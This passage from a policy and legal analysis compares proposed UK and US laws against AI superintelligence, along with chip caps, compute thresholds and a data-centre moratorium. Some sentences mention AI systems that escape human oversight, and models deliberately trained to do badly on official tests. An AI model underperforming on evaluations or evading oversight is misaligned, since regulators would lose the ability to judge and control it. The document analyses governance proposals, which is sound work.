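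Compulsory insurance, which Weil also recommends, would deal with part of the problem. A developer would need cover before training or releasing a powerful model, and an insurer with billions at stake would inspect the company and charge more for bad practice. Most American states require drivers to carry insurance for similar reasons. But an insurer has limited assets too, and it would never have to pay a claim for human extinction. It would have a financial reason to reduce that risk only to the extent that the law made it pay for the risk in advance.

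Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has designed such a system for crime in general. Each offence carries a fine, and everyone must have an insurer who will pay it. Private bounty hunters look for offenders, and whoever proves an offence collects the fine. Because insurers lose money when their clients offend, they agree with each client on how to prevent it. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* explains that Hanson would jail people only for being uninsured.

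The website's author applies the idea to AI. A company would owe an enormous fine for training a model more powerful than today's, whether or not the model did any harm, and the first person to expose the violation would receive the money. Because the fine is for training the model, the state could collect it before the model caused human extinction. Every employee would have a reason to report a secret project, and insurers would demand audits of any client that might be involved in one.

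The scheme's success depends on a clear definition of the offence. Extinction Bounties says that the details can, and probably should, be "left a little fuzzy", which is bad advice when the rewards are so large. Insurers cannot price an undefined offence, and bounty hunters would bring cases against harmless research in the hope of a fortune. The scheme also keeps prison. For offenders who cannot pay even after losing their jobs and houses, Extinction Bounties calls ordinary jail "a fine fallback plan" and suggests that they might work off the debt from their cells. Hardly anyone could pay such a large fine, so jail would become the usual penalty for people without enough insurance.

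At least one American legislator has proposed moving liability in the opposite direction. In February, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". These are harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy at least $1 billion of property, either through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or through an AI system that acts on its own in a way that would be criminal in a human. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol and publish a report on the model when releasing it. The bill would not have protected developers who caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

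The case for such a shield is that a company following public safety rules would know its legal position, and that the threat of ruin might otherwise keep careful developers out of the field while careless ones carried on. But the shield would have undone Weil's scheme where it matters most, because an accident that kills hundreds of people is the sort of warning he wants developers to pay for. The developer would also have written the protocol that protected it. Under ControlAI's draft, by contrast, following a voluntary code is no defence for someone who deliberately works towards superintelligence.

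## How the bills define the crime and set the sentence

The two bills would send people to prison for different things. The UK bill defines superintelligence only by the damage a system could do to the British state, while the US bill also covers any system that outperforms people at most tasks. The UK bill also applies at an earlier stage of ordinary AI development, because a developer can commit its main offence by deliberately making a system much better at hacking.

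ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write the British text. That draft is about four months older than the bill Sobel presented to Parliament, so the two may differ in detail.

### What the UK draft counts as superintelligence

Under section 3 of ControlAI's draft, an AI system is an artificial superintelligence if it can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

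The definition does not mention intelligence. A system that could do little except disable military communications might be illegal, while one that outperformed every living mathematician would be legal if it could not threaten the state. The system also does not have to act on its own, so a weapon operated by a hostile government could count. Sobel had earlier proposed a narrower definition in an amendment to give Britain an AI "kill switch". According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that definition covered systems that could "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability.

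The draft leaves unclear how many of the four authorities a system must be able to defeat. If it must defeat all four, only something close to the popular idea of superintelligence qualifies. If one is enough, a hacking tool that the police cannot trace might qualify, provided it could seriously damage national security. The Interpretation Act 1978 requires courts to read plural words as including the singular unless the context suggests otherwise, which favours the wider reading.

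Since nobody is known to have built a system that could defeat the British state, prosecutors would mostly rely on what the draft calls precursor skills. These are abilities whose growth suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The home secretary would have to list four of them in regulations:

- **Cyberattack:** gaining unauthorised access to computer systems or networks.
- **Manipulation:** persuading or deceiving people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm to themselves or others, or endanger public safety, public health or national security.
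- **Acquiring money:** obtaining enough funds, credit or revenue to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- **Dangerous technology:** designing, making, modifying or procuring technology that seriously endangers the public, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and robots or vehicles that can injure people.

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", meaning without meaningful human direction. A person who only gives the system access or carries out its instructions does not count as directing it. The list still covers some ordinary commercial products. An AI agent that could run a profitable online shop unaided would have the third skill, and one that could design delivery drones might have the fourth. The home secretary could add skills if both Houses of Parliament approved.

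### Intention and recklessness in the UK draft

Section 7 creates the main offence, which a person can commit in two ways. The first is to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or to "facilitate" its development. Under the draft, activities designed to facilitate superintelligence include any work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. A developer who deliberately trained an agent to be much better at running a business could be guilty, even if they had never thought about superintelligence. So could anyone working to automate AI research, which the draft also bans separately.

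Under section 7(3), a developer charged with the intentional offence cannot use as a defence that the work was meant to be beneficial, that it followed a voluntary code of practice, or that it was an adjunct to research for another purpose. The last exclusion prevents a company from building superintelligence under the label of medical research, but it also means that a real medical researcher cannot rely on the medical purpose.

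The other way to commit the offence is to act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence. Under section 8, the prosecution must prove that this risk was substantial and that the defendant either failed to give it due consideration or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

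A developer who never thought about the risk could therefore be reckless. English criminal law usually treats people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop, and the fire spread, causing about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed their convictions because they had not realised that the fire might spread. ControlAI's test is stricter. It compares defendants with people who know as much as they do, which might still acquit the boys but would do little to help an AI specialist.

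The draft then makes the first element of recklessness much easier to prove. The court must presume a substantial risk if the defendant's activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or had a material connection with one. ControlAI presumably included this because no prosecutor could calculate the probability that a particular training run would lead to superintelligence. But improvement in a precursor skill doesn't by itself show a substantial risk, since a model can become much better at hacking and still be nowhere near able to defeat the army.

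The draft does not say whether a defendant may rebut this presumption. The next subsection, on developers who ignore official safety precautions, allows for "evidence to the contrary", so a prosecutor could argue that ControlAI deliberately left those words out of the presumption. British courts would probably resist that reading, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case that also carried a maximum sentence of life, the House of Lords considered a law that required defendants to prove they had not known they were carrying drugs. Most of the judges thought defendants should only have to produce some evidence that they had not known, which the prosecution would then have to disprove.

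The phrase "material improvement" is also imprecise. Section 13 calls an improvement material if an expert in testing AI would see it as a "meaningful increase" in the system's ability. This definition formally applies only to section 13, which deals with precautions, but a court would probably apply it to the main offence too. The definition sets no minimum level of skill, so a student whose small model goes from failing every beginner's hacking exercise to passing half of them has arguably produced a meaningful increase.

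The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions, including filtering dangerous material out of training data and making sure that training does not reward a precursor skill. Ignoring a relevant precaution would prove reckless disregard unless there was evidence to the contrary. Courts would also have to consider any additional precautions a developer took, but only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence. A device for switching off a superintelligent system would not count, because it is meant to manage the danger once the system exists.

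### Life sentences and shared responsibility

Under the draft, an individual convicted of the main offence could go to prison for any term up to life, with no minimum. Judges would have to consider the offender's role and degree of control, whether they had senior decision-making authority, what they did to reduce the risk, and whether they cooperated with the authorities. Senior authority covers directors, including people who control a company without holding the title, and anyone with a significant part in managing the work. A chief executive should therefore expect a longer sentence than a junior programmer convicted of the same offence.

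A company's fine could reach 10% of its worldwide turnover, or £18 million if its turnover is below £180 million. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could face a fine of £2 billion, plus up to about £2.7 million for each day it carried on. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act, by comparison, limits fines to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

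Forfeiture could cost a company more than the fine. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the relevant model weights, data, code, records and hardware, then order them destroyed unless investigators needed them. The draft makes no exception for property that belongs to someone else, so a cloud provider could lose chips it had rented to a developer.

Section 22 is the broadest provision on individuals. It treats anyone who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, as having committed the offence themselves. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent or knowledge. Under ordinary English law, someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they intended to assist or encourage it, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *R v Jogee* (2016).

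Section 22 offers a defence instead, and the defendant must establish all three parts of it:

1. They had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might contribute to an offence.
2. They could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.
3. They took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

For example, a technician might keep the chips running at a company that publicly says it wants to build superintelligence. That technician could hardly claim to have had no way of knowing that the work *might* contribute to an offence. It is also unclear what reasonable steps the technician could take, other than asking a manager or resigning. ControlAI has a reason for covering so many people, since large companies divide work among many employees, who can each blame the others. But a defence that required either reasonable ignorance or reasonable precautions, rather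 than both, would still catch executives who chose not to find out.

### The US definition changed in September

The US bill's definition of superintelligence narrowed between its announcement and its introduction. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their 23 September release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted, defined it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the introduced bill's text in similar terms, as do Cappelletti and the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

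These changes could decide whether a company's existing products are legal. A model that merely equals people at coding, translation, legal research and many other tasks fits the first definition but not the second. The later release also omits the words about easy modification. If the bill omits them too, a company could lawfully build a system that needed only a little more training to become superintelligent. Keeping the words would prevent that, but a developer would then have to predict how anyone might modify its model.

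The bill has always had an alternative definition based on danger. It covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities. Ganglani argues that a narrow model that could design a pathogen might qualify. That seems doubtful on Stan's account of the text, since designing a pathogen is only one part of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A system that could also obtain the materials, arrange production and release the pathogen would fit the definition much better.

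The bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also restrict some systems that have dangerous capabilities associated with superintelligence. Stan reports that the separate pause on "advanced" AI would apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the new department to build or sell these systems.

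### Who could go to prison in the United States

The sponsors' press release applies the 20-year maximum to any "persons" who try to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause, but the bill itself seems to be narrower. According to Tom's Guide, "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law could face prison and fines. Cappelletti also reports that the maximum applies "in some cases". Ganglani thinks the researchers who build the systems could, in principle, go to prison too, but that is hard to reconcile with a rule aimed at decision-makers.

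American law generally defines recklessness more narrowly than ControlAI does. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Unless the US bill defines the word differently, an executive who never suspected that a model might cross the legal line would not be guilty. An executive who had told journalists that the model might match people in every area would struggle to claim this. The rule therefore gives executives a reason to say less about how powerful their models are, although the public would benefit from hearing more.

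Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes it as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. When The Daily Wire covered the announcement, Sanders's office had not explained how the punishment would work or whether the company's assets would be sold. Tom's Guide describes a milder penalty, in which a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

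A company such as Google could lose permission to work on advanced AI and still keep its search engine, its email service and most of its employees. Dissolving the company would end all of these and mainly harm people who had nothing to do with the crime, so a court would probably be reluctant to go that far. For a start-up that only develops AI, the two penalties would have nearly the same effect, because without permission to build advanced systems it would have no business left.

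### A coding model that learns to break in

Suppose an engineer at a London company trains a model to find and repair faults in software. Before the training, the model could break into 2 of 50 practice networks without help, and afterwards it can break into 30. It has not attacked any real system, and the engineer never wanted to build superintelligence.

To convict the engineer of the intentional offence under ControlAI's draft, the prosecution would have to prove that the training was designed to improve the model's hacking. It would probably fail if the engineer had rewarded the model only for successful repairs, because the hacking would then be a by-product. If the engineer had also rewarded the model for exploiting each fault, to check that the fault was real, the training would have been partly designed to improve its hacking, and the engineer could be guilty. Aiming to make software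 safer would be no defence, though the judge could consider any steps to reduce the risk when sentencing.

A charge of recklessness is more threatening because it does not require the engineer to have wanted the model to hack. The test results would probably establish a material improvement, and the court would then presume a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable engineer would not have gone ahead. It could point out that finding a fault is the first step towards exploiting it, and that the official precautions would have to cover skills that carry over from one to the other. The engineer could offer evidence of filtering attack code out of the training data, testing the model regularly and stopping as soon as the results came in.

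The engineer's conduct after the tests might therefore decide the case. If the engineer stopped, the prosecution would have to argue that starting was unreasonable. If the engineer trained the model for another month, the prosecution could argue that the engineer had ignored the warning in the test results, and each further day would count as another offence. The draft's three-part defence would add little here, because an engineer who was reckless could not have taken all reasonable steps, and one who was not would not need the defence.

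The engineer's colleagues would need it much more. If the engineer was guilty, a head of research who had approved the project would be partly responsible, and would be guilty too unless all three parts of the defence applied. The tester who discovered the problem might also have taken part in the activities. To address this, ControlAI would require the home secretary to protect people who report accidental results, provided they had taken the required precautions. But the law would take effect three months after royal assent, and the home secretary would have six months to set up the protection, so for up to three months a tester might have to incriminate themselves to report a problem.

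The engineer and the company might also have broken the separate rule on precautions, which is punishable by a fine. ControlAI will need to correct its draft before anyone can be fined, because the penalty clause refers to the wrong subsection.

If the same engineer built the same model in California, it would not count as superintelligence under either part of the US definition. The model is good at one kind of task, so it does not exceed human performance in most domains, and being able to break into 30 practice networks is far from being able to destroy humanity.

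The pause on advanced AI could still apply. If the training took 10^25 operations or more, the project would be illegal while the pause lasted, even if the model had remained bad at hacking. If the engineer had only made small adjustments to a large existing model, whether the pause applied would depend on whether the law counted the operations used to train the original. The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, citing unauthorised cyberattacks as an example. The department might therefore order the company to remove the model's new hacking skill, and the company would risk punishment if it refused.

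Even if the project was illegal, the Californian engineer would probably not face the 20-year sentence. The same work could therefore lead to a life sentence for an engineer in London and no prison sentence for one in California. The Californian prosecution would have to prove that the law covered the model and that a decision-maker had recklessly allowed the work. The company's records of its computer use and any legal advice the executive had received would be important evidence for either side.

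### Ordinary staff and academics

Although the US bill focuses on decision-makers, ordinary employees could still be prosecuted. Federal law punishes anyone who knowingly helps someone commit a federal crime as if they had committed it themselves, so an engineer who helped a chief executive evade the ban might be charged. The engineer's lawyer could cite *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), in which the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors use conspiracy law against someone whose participation the crime always involved and whom Congress had chosen not to punish. It is uncertain whether that principle would protect engineers. Congress could settle the matter by stating that employees without decision-making power commit no offence.

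If Tom's Guide is right about "unaffiliated individuals", an amateur working alone who recklessly built a banned system could go to prison, while an employee who did the same on a manager's instructions might not. This makes some sense, because the amateur alone decides what to build. A professor who runs a university laboratory is harder to classify, because they belong to an institution but also decide what the laboratory does. In practice, few academics could afford a training run of 10^25 operations, so the pause would seldom affect their own models.

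ControlAI's draft has no such minimum size and no exemption for universities. The home secretary would have to keep the burden of official precautions proportionate to the risk, which should help small laboratories, but this rule does not limit the main offence. A safety researcher who deliberately trained a small model to deceive or hack, in order to learn how to prevent such behaviour, could commit the intentional offence. Such research is common, and ControlAI probably does not want to stop all of it.

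Government researchers would not be exempt either, because the ban on developing superintelligence binds the Crown. The AI Security Institute tests how well models can hack, and its testers sometimes give a model extra training to see what it could do. If that training materially improved the model's hacking, the institute's staff would have the same problem as the safety researcher. An exemption for approved safety research would solve this, but companies would then try to get as much of their work as possible classed as safety research.

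### Is the offence too vague?

Critics object that nobody can obey a ban on superintelligence without knowing what it is. Ganglani calls a law that jails researchers for building something undefined "a statement of fear, not a framework for safety". He also claims that no present model comes close to meeting the US definition, while Reason magazine says the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already run. Part of the disagreement may come from the change in wording, since "match or exceed" covers far more systems than "exceeds". But people could easily disagree about whether the same model meets even the narrower wording.

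The phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" leaves unclear which humans a model must outperform. A model might write better computer code than most adults, most professional programmers, or anyone alive. It is also unclear how to count domains. Law could be one domain or fifty, from tax to maritime salvage, and a model might beat people at thirty of the fifty. A company could therefore pass or fail depending on how someone drew up the list. There is no agreed test, and the people selling the models have commercial reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI's president, for example, was describing a new product when he said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

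American legislators also disagree on how to define superintelligence. According to the legislative tracker Congress Docket, another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines it as AI that can operate autonomously over the long term, outperform humans across domains and potentially modify itself to escape human control. A system that outperformed humans at everything but could not modify itself might be superintelligent under the Sanders bill but not under S. 2938. That bill also sets its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill.

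The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid, and courts can strike down those that do not. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that increased sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. The provision had required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of most laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

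The part of the US definition about human performance is probably safer from legal challenge, because a jury could look at a system's actual test results. The part about destroying humanity is more vulnerable because no one can test it directly, so experts would have to imagine what the system might do and how people would respond. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires that people be able to foresee what the criminal law forbids.

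ControlAI defines superintelligence by its effects. A court would have to decide only whether a system could overcome the state's defences, without measuring its intelligence or counting the domains in which it excels. This avoids the dispute over whether current models are as clever as people. But it makes the definition harder to test, since nobody would let a suspect system attack the armed forces as an experiment. Military experts would have to give an opinion instead, and much of their evidence would be secret.

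The draft deals with this by relying mainly on the precursor skills, which people can test, rather than on the definition of superintelligence. The regulations could specify test methods and thresholds for deciding whether an improvement is material, so that a developer could compare a model's score with a published number. Before making the regulations, the home secretary would have to tell Parliament which dangers they address and why they go no further than necessary. The home secretary would also have to review that assessment at least every six months.

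The draft says that these thresholds are evidence but "not conclusive evidence", so a developer whose model stayed just below the threshold could still be prosecuted. ControlAI has a good reason for this, since companies could otherwise train dangerous models to do badly on the official test. But the flexibility least benefits honest developers, who want to know in advance whether their work is legal.

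An official who could give developers a binding answer in advance on whether a project was lawful would help them more than a better definition. The US bill comes closer to this, because companies would need the department's permission for advanced systems and could ask what that permission covered. ControlAI's draft has no procedure for advance approval. Ministers could order a developer to stop by issuing a suspension notice, but they could not promise that a project was lawful.

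Supporters of the draft could not rely only on public prosecutors' judgement to protect harmless researchers, because private citizens can also start prosecutions in England and Wales. Parliament required the attorney general's consent for prosecutions under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, but ControlAI's draft contains no such requirement. A campaign group could therefore try to prosecute an AI engineer. The director of public prosecutions could take over the case and stop it, but the engineer would already have been accused of a crime that carries a life sentence.

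## Restricting developers' access to computers

A limit on computing power is much less vague than a ban on superintelligence. Inspectors can count chips, and engineers can estimate before a training run how many operations it will take. A frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips to train, so governments would have only a few companies to watch. David Krueger, who researches AI risk, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people used to think nobody could regulate AI because anyone could build it on a laptop in a garage. He called the hardware "the main point for intervention", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

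A law could limit what anyone may own or run, put duties on the suppliers of computing power, or order a particular developer to switch machines off.

### Caps on chips and training runs

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very low limit of "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024". GPUs are graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. Keeping nine in a garage would be illegal unless they were monitored internationally. The number is an example, and the book's website, in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, also gives it as "(say) eight" and names the chip as NVIDIA's H100. Nine would cost at least $270,000. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they do not know where the danger begins. They would rather set the limit too low, which would hamper a few people's projects, than too high, which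 they think would kill everyone.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require governments to register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and send a list to an international body. Companies could keep their large data centres, but owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers do. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because clusters below that size are harder to find, though they say the limit might have to fall to eight.

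The draft also limits training runs, whatever chips they use:

- **Above 10^24 operations**, training is illegal.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations**, a developer must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing.
- **Below 10^22 operations**, nobody needs permission.

A stricter limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. The weights of many such models are public, so governments cannot stop people from using them but can try to stop people from making them much more capable. The international body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

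In his paper for the 2023 summit, Miotti proposed the same global cap of 10^24 operations but would have let a single international laboratory exceed it. Both versions would be stricter than a freeze at the present level of AI because, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but companies could not lawfully train new ones of that size.

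### How long a chip cap would last

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so in a year eight H100s perform

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^23 operations.

OpenAI has not published the size of the training run for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take eight H100 chips about 200 years. The legal thresholds are far apart when converted to time on the same hardware.

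| Operations | What the threshold does | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Training needs approval (Scher and colleagues) | 5 weeks |
| 10^23 | Limit on further training of existing models (Scher and colleagues) | 1 year |
| 10^24 | Training illegal (Scher and colleagues; Miotti) | 10 years |
| 10^25 | Training paused (the US bill) | 100 years |
| 10^26 | AI counts as "advanced" (Senate bill S. 2938) | 1,000 years |

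Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach 10^24 in only two years. They assume twice as many chips, a less precise type of arithmetic that runs twice as fast, and chips that achieve 50% of their maximum speed. On these assumptions, a cluster just small enough to escape registration could pass the 10^23 limit in about ten weeks, so the cap on chips would do little to enforce that limit.

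Better algorithms would shorten all these times. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls roughly threefold a year. After five years at that rate, it would be about 240 times lower, and eight H100s could match GPT-4 with less than a year's training. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so a reduction of that size could take anywhere from about three to nine years.

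Other evidence suggests different rates. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour for ControlAI, cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and costs about $73 today. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, but part of the fall came from cheaper computing rather than better algorithms. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the largest improvements help big training runs much more than small ones. If so, progress on small clusters is slower than the threefold figure suggests, and a chip cap would remain effective for longer.

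Matching GPT-4 is also a long way from superintelligence. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and many later models are much better. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, 25 times as many as GPT-4. At the threefold rate, it would take almost eight years of progress before eight H100s could match Grok 4 with a year of training. These figures show how quickly a fixed cap weakens, but they don't show when nine chips would become dangerous, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need.

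The cap would have to keep falling to give constant protection. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms. At the threefold rate, a cap of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three.

Scher and colleagues accept this objection, and it is one of their main reasons for also wanting to ban research on better algorithms. They write that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable. Without the research ban, the cap would probably delay the danger by only a few years, unless governments inspected computers in people's homes.

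Even if a ban slowed ordinary progress, a single invention could make it fail suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Another invention of that size would remove almost two years of a cap's protection at once.

### Gamers, scientists and small firms

The caps would not affect gamers at first. According to NVIDIA's published figures, the RTX 5090, one of its fastest gaming cards, has between a fifth and two fifths of an H100's speed, depending on the type of arithmetic. A limit of eight H100s would therefore allow about 20 to 40 such cards, and few people have that many at home. But if the limit fell by two-thirds each year, a single card would exceed it after about three years.

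H100 chips usually come in servers of eight, so a university department would pass Yudkowsky and Soares's limit when it bought a second server and the draft treaty's when it bought a third. Under the treaty, it could keep using the machines, but with monitoring. The approval rule for training runs is more intrusive. A run of 10^22 operations takes about 7,000 hours of H100 time, which costs around $20,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour. A doctoral student or small company with a slightly larger budget would have to show their code and data to officials and get written permission from both the United States and China.

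Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks people exaggerate the danger to freedom. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he defends Plan A, under which the United States and China would register chip factories, their customers and data centres. He compares the plan with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. These controls inconvenience doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not created a police state. Alexander expects chip registration to raise prices by perhaps a few percent, and says nobody would need a licence for a laptop or phone.

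His comparison works well for factories and data centres, which are few and belong to large companies, but less well for a cap of eight chips, which would affect thousands of laboratories and small firms. Plan A would also ban training new models with public weights after 2030. Alexander says this would be a real loss of freedom, though he suspects companies may have stopped giving away such expensive models by then.

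Critics consider Yudkowsky and Soares's cap extreme. Transformer's *Book Review* calls their remedies "draconian". In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier writes that mainstream AI safety organisations see such policies as impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy. "Ruinous" seems too strong for the draft treaty, since businesses could keep using existing models. But investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres because they expect better models, and Scher and colleagues concede that industry and financial markets would suffer.

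Collier has a better argument against the reasoning behind such a low cap. Yudkowsky and Soares want it very low because they think AI could go from harmless to unstoppable with little warning. She says most AI safety researchers expect more continuous progress. If they are right, a government could start with a much higher limit and lower it when tests showed that models were becoming dangerous. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a government that waits for such tests may already have let someone train a model that is too dangerous. Their reply supports caution, but it doesn't give a reason to choose 10^24 over 10^25.

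### Training spread over many sites

A developer might try to avoid a cap by dividing a training run among many small clusters. The draft treaty defines chips networked to work together as one cluster, even if they are in different places, and it limits the total number of operations used in training. Splitting up a run that exceeds the limit would not make it legal, but would make it harder for inspectors to notice.

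Alexander argues that dispersed training is not yet a serious threat, because communication between distant chips is slow. He says the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model and used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer devices grew enough to change this, Plan A would limit and tax the devices or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they could not train AI.

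These figures are more reassuring for Plan A than for the stricter proposals. If a frontier run takes 5 × 10^26 operations, 0.1% of that is 5 × 10^23, which is half the draft treaty's absolute limit and 50 times the level at which a developer would need approval. A government that sets a lower cap can rely less on the difficulty of dispersed training.

### Registers of who receives computing power

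Section 12 of ControlAI's draft would regulate suppliers of AI computing power but would not cap the amount. The home secretary could designate companies that make, supply or control this computing power in Britain, starting with the largest. Each would have to record who receives it, how much they receive and, as far as the supplier knows, what they want it for. The home secretary could see these records on request and would also receive regular reports on each supplier's total capacity and largest customers.

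Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it knew or suspected was using computing power to commit an offence under the bill. British banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering, but they have decades of experience with suspicious payments. A cloud company usually cannot tell from the number of chips a customer rents whether the customer is training a weather model or an agent that can hack. The draft would require the home secretary to publish guidance on warning signs. Without good guidance, suppliers would probably protect themselves by reporting too many customers.

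The records would be least informative about the most important companies, which are developers with their own data centres. Such a developer might count as a supplier, because it "controls" computing power, and would then have to report its total capacity. But the section requires suppliers to describe the people to whom they make computing power available, and these do not clearly include their own research teams. ControlAI could fix this by also requiring companies to record their own use.

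Registration is mild compared with the draft's life sentences. A supplier that failed to keep proper records would face a civil penalty, and only someone who lied or destroyed records to conceal information could go to prison, for up to two years. Chipmakers in the United States already have comparable duties. According to Astral Codex Ten, they must check their customers' identities and security under rules that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China.

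### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders tried to restrict the supply of computing power six months before he introduced his ban on superintelligence. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

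Existing data centres could keep operating under the moratorium, which greatly limits how much it could reduce the risk of extinction. Many existing sites are far larger than 20 megawatts, but even a site of that size can run about 14,000 H100s if each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At the speeds assumed above, those chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about six weeks.

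The bill's findings cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe people out, but the bill also has other aims. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to make the government approve AI products before release, share the industry's wealth with workers, and ensure that new data centres create union jobs and do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. One of those laws would also have to state that it ends the moratorium. Data centre construction could therefore remain illegal even if scientists proved that superintelligence was safe, for example because Congress had not agreed on a law about electricity prices.

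The bill contains no criminal penalties, so nobody would go to prison merely for breaking the moratorium. The energy secretary could demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. If a company built despite the moratorium, the government would probably have to ask a court for an injunction.

Leahy and Alfour oppose such a moratorium, even though they want superintelligence banned. They argue that AI companies would invest in better algorithms, run more powerful systems in their existing data centres, or build new ones abroad. They also call it "unilateral disarmament", since China would have no reason to stop. They prefer international limits that take effect only once enough countries join.

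Sanders's bill would partly address the point about moving abroad by banning exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so American companies would lose most of their foreign customers for this equipment. The ban would slow construction abroad as long as other countries depended on American technology, but it would also give them a strong reason to develop their own.

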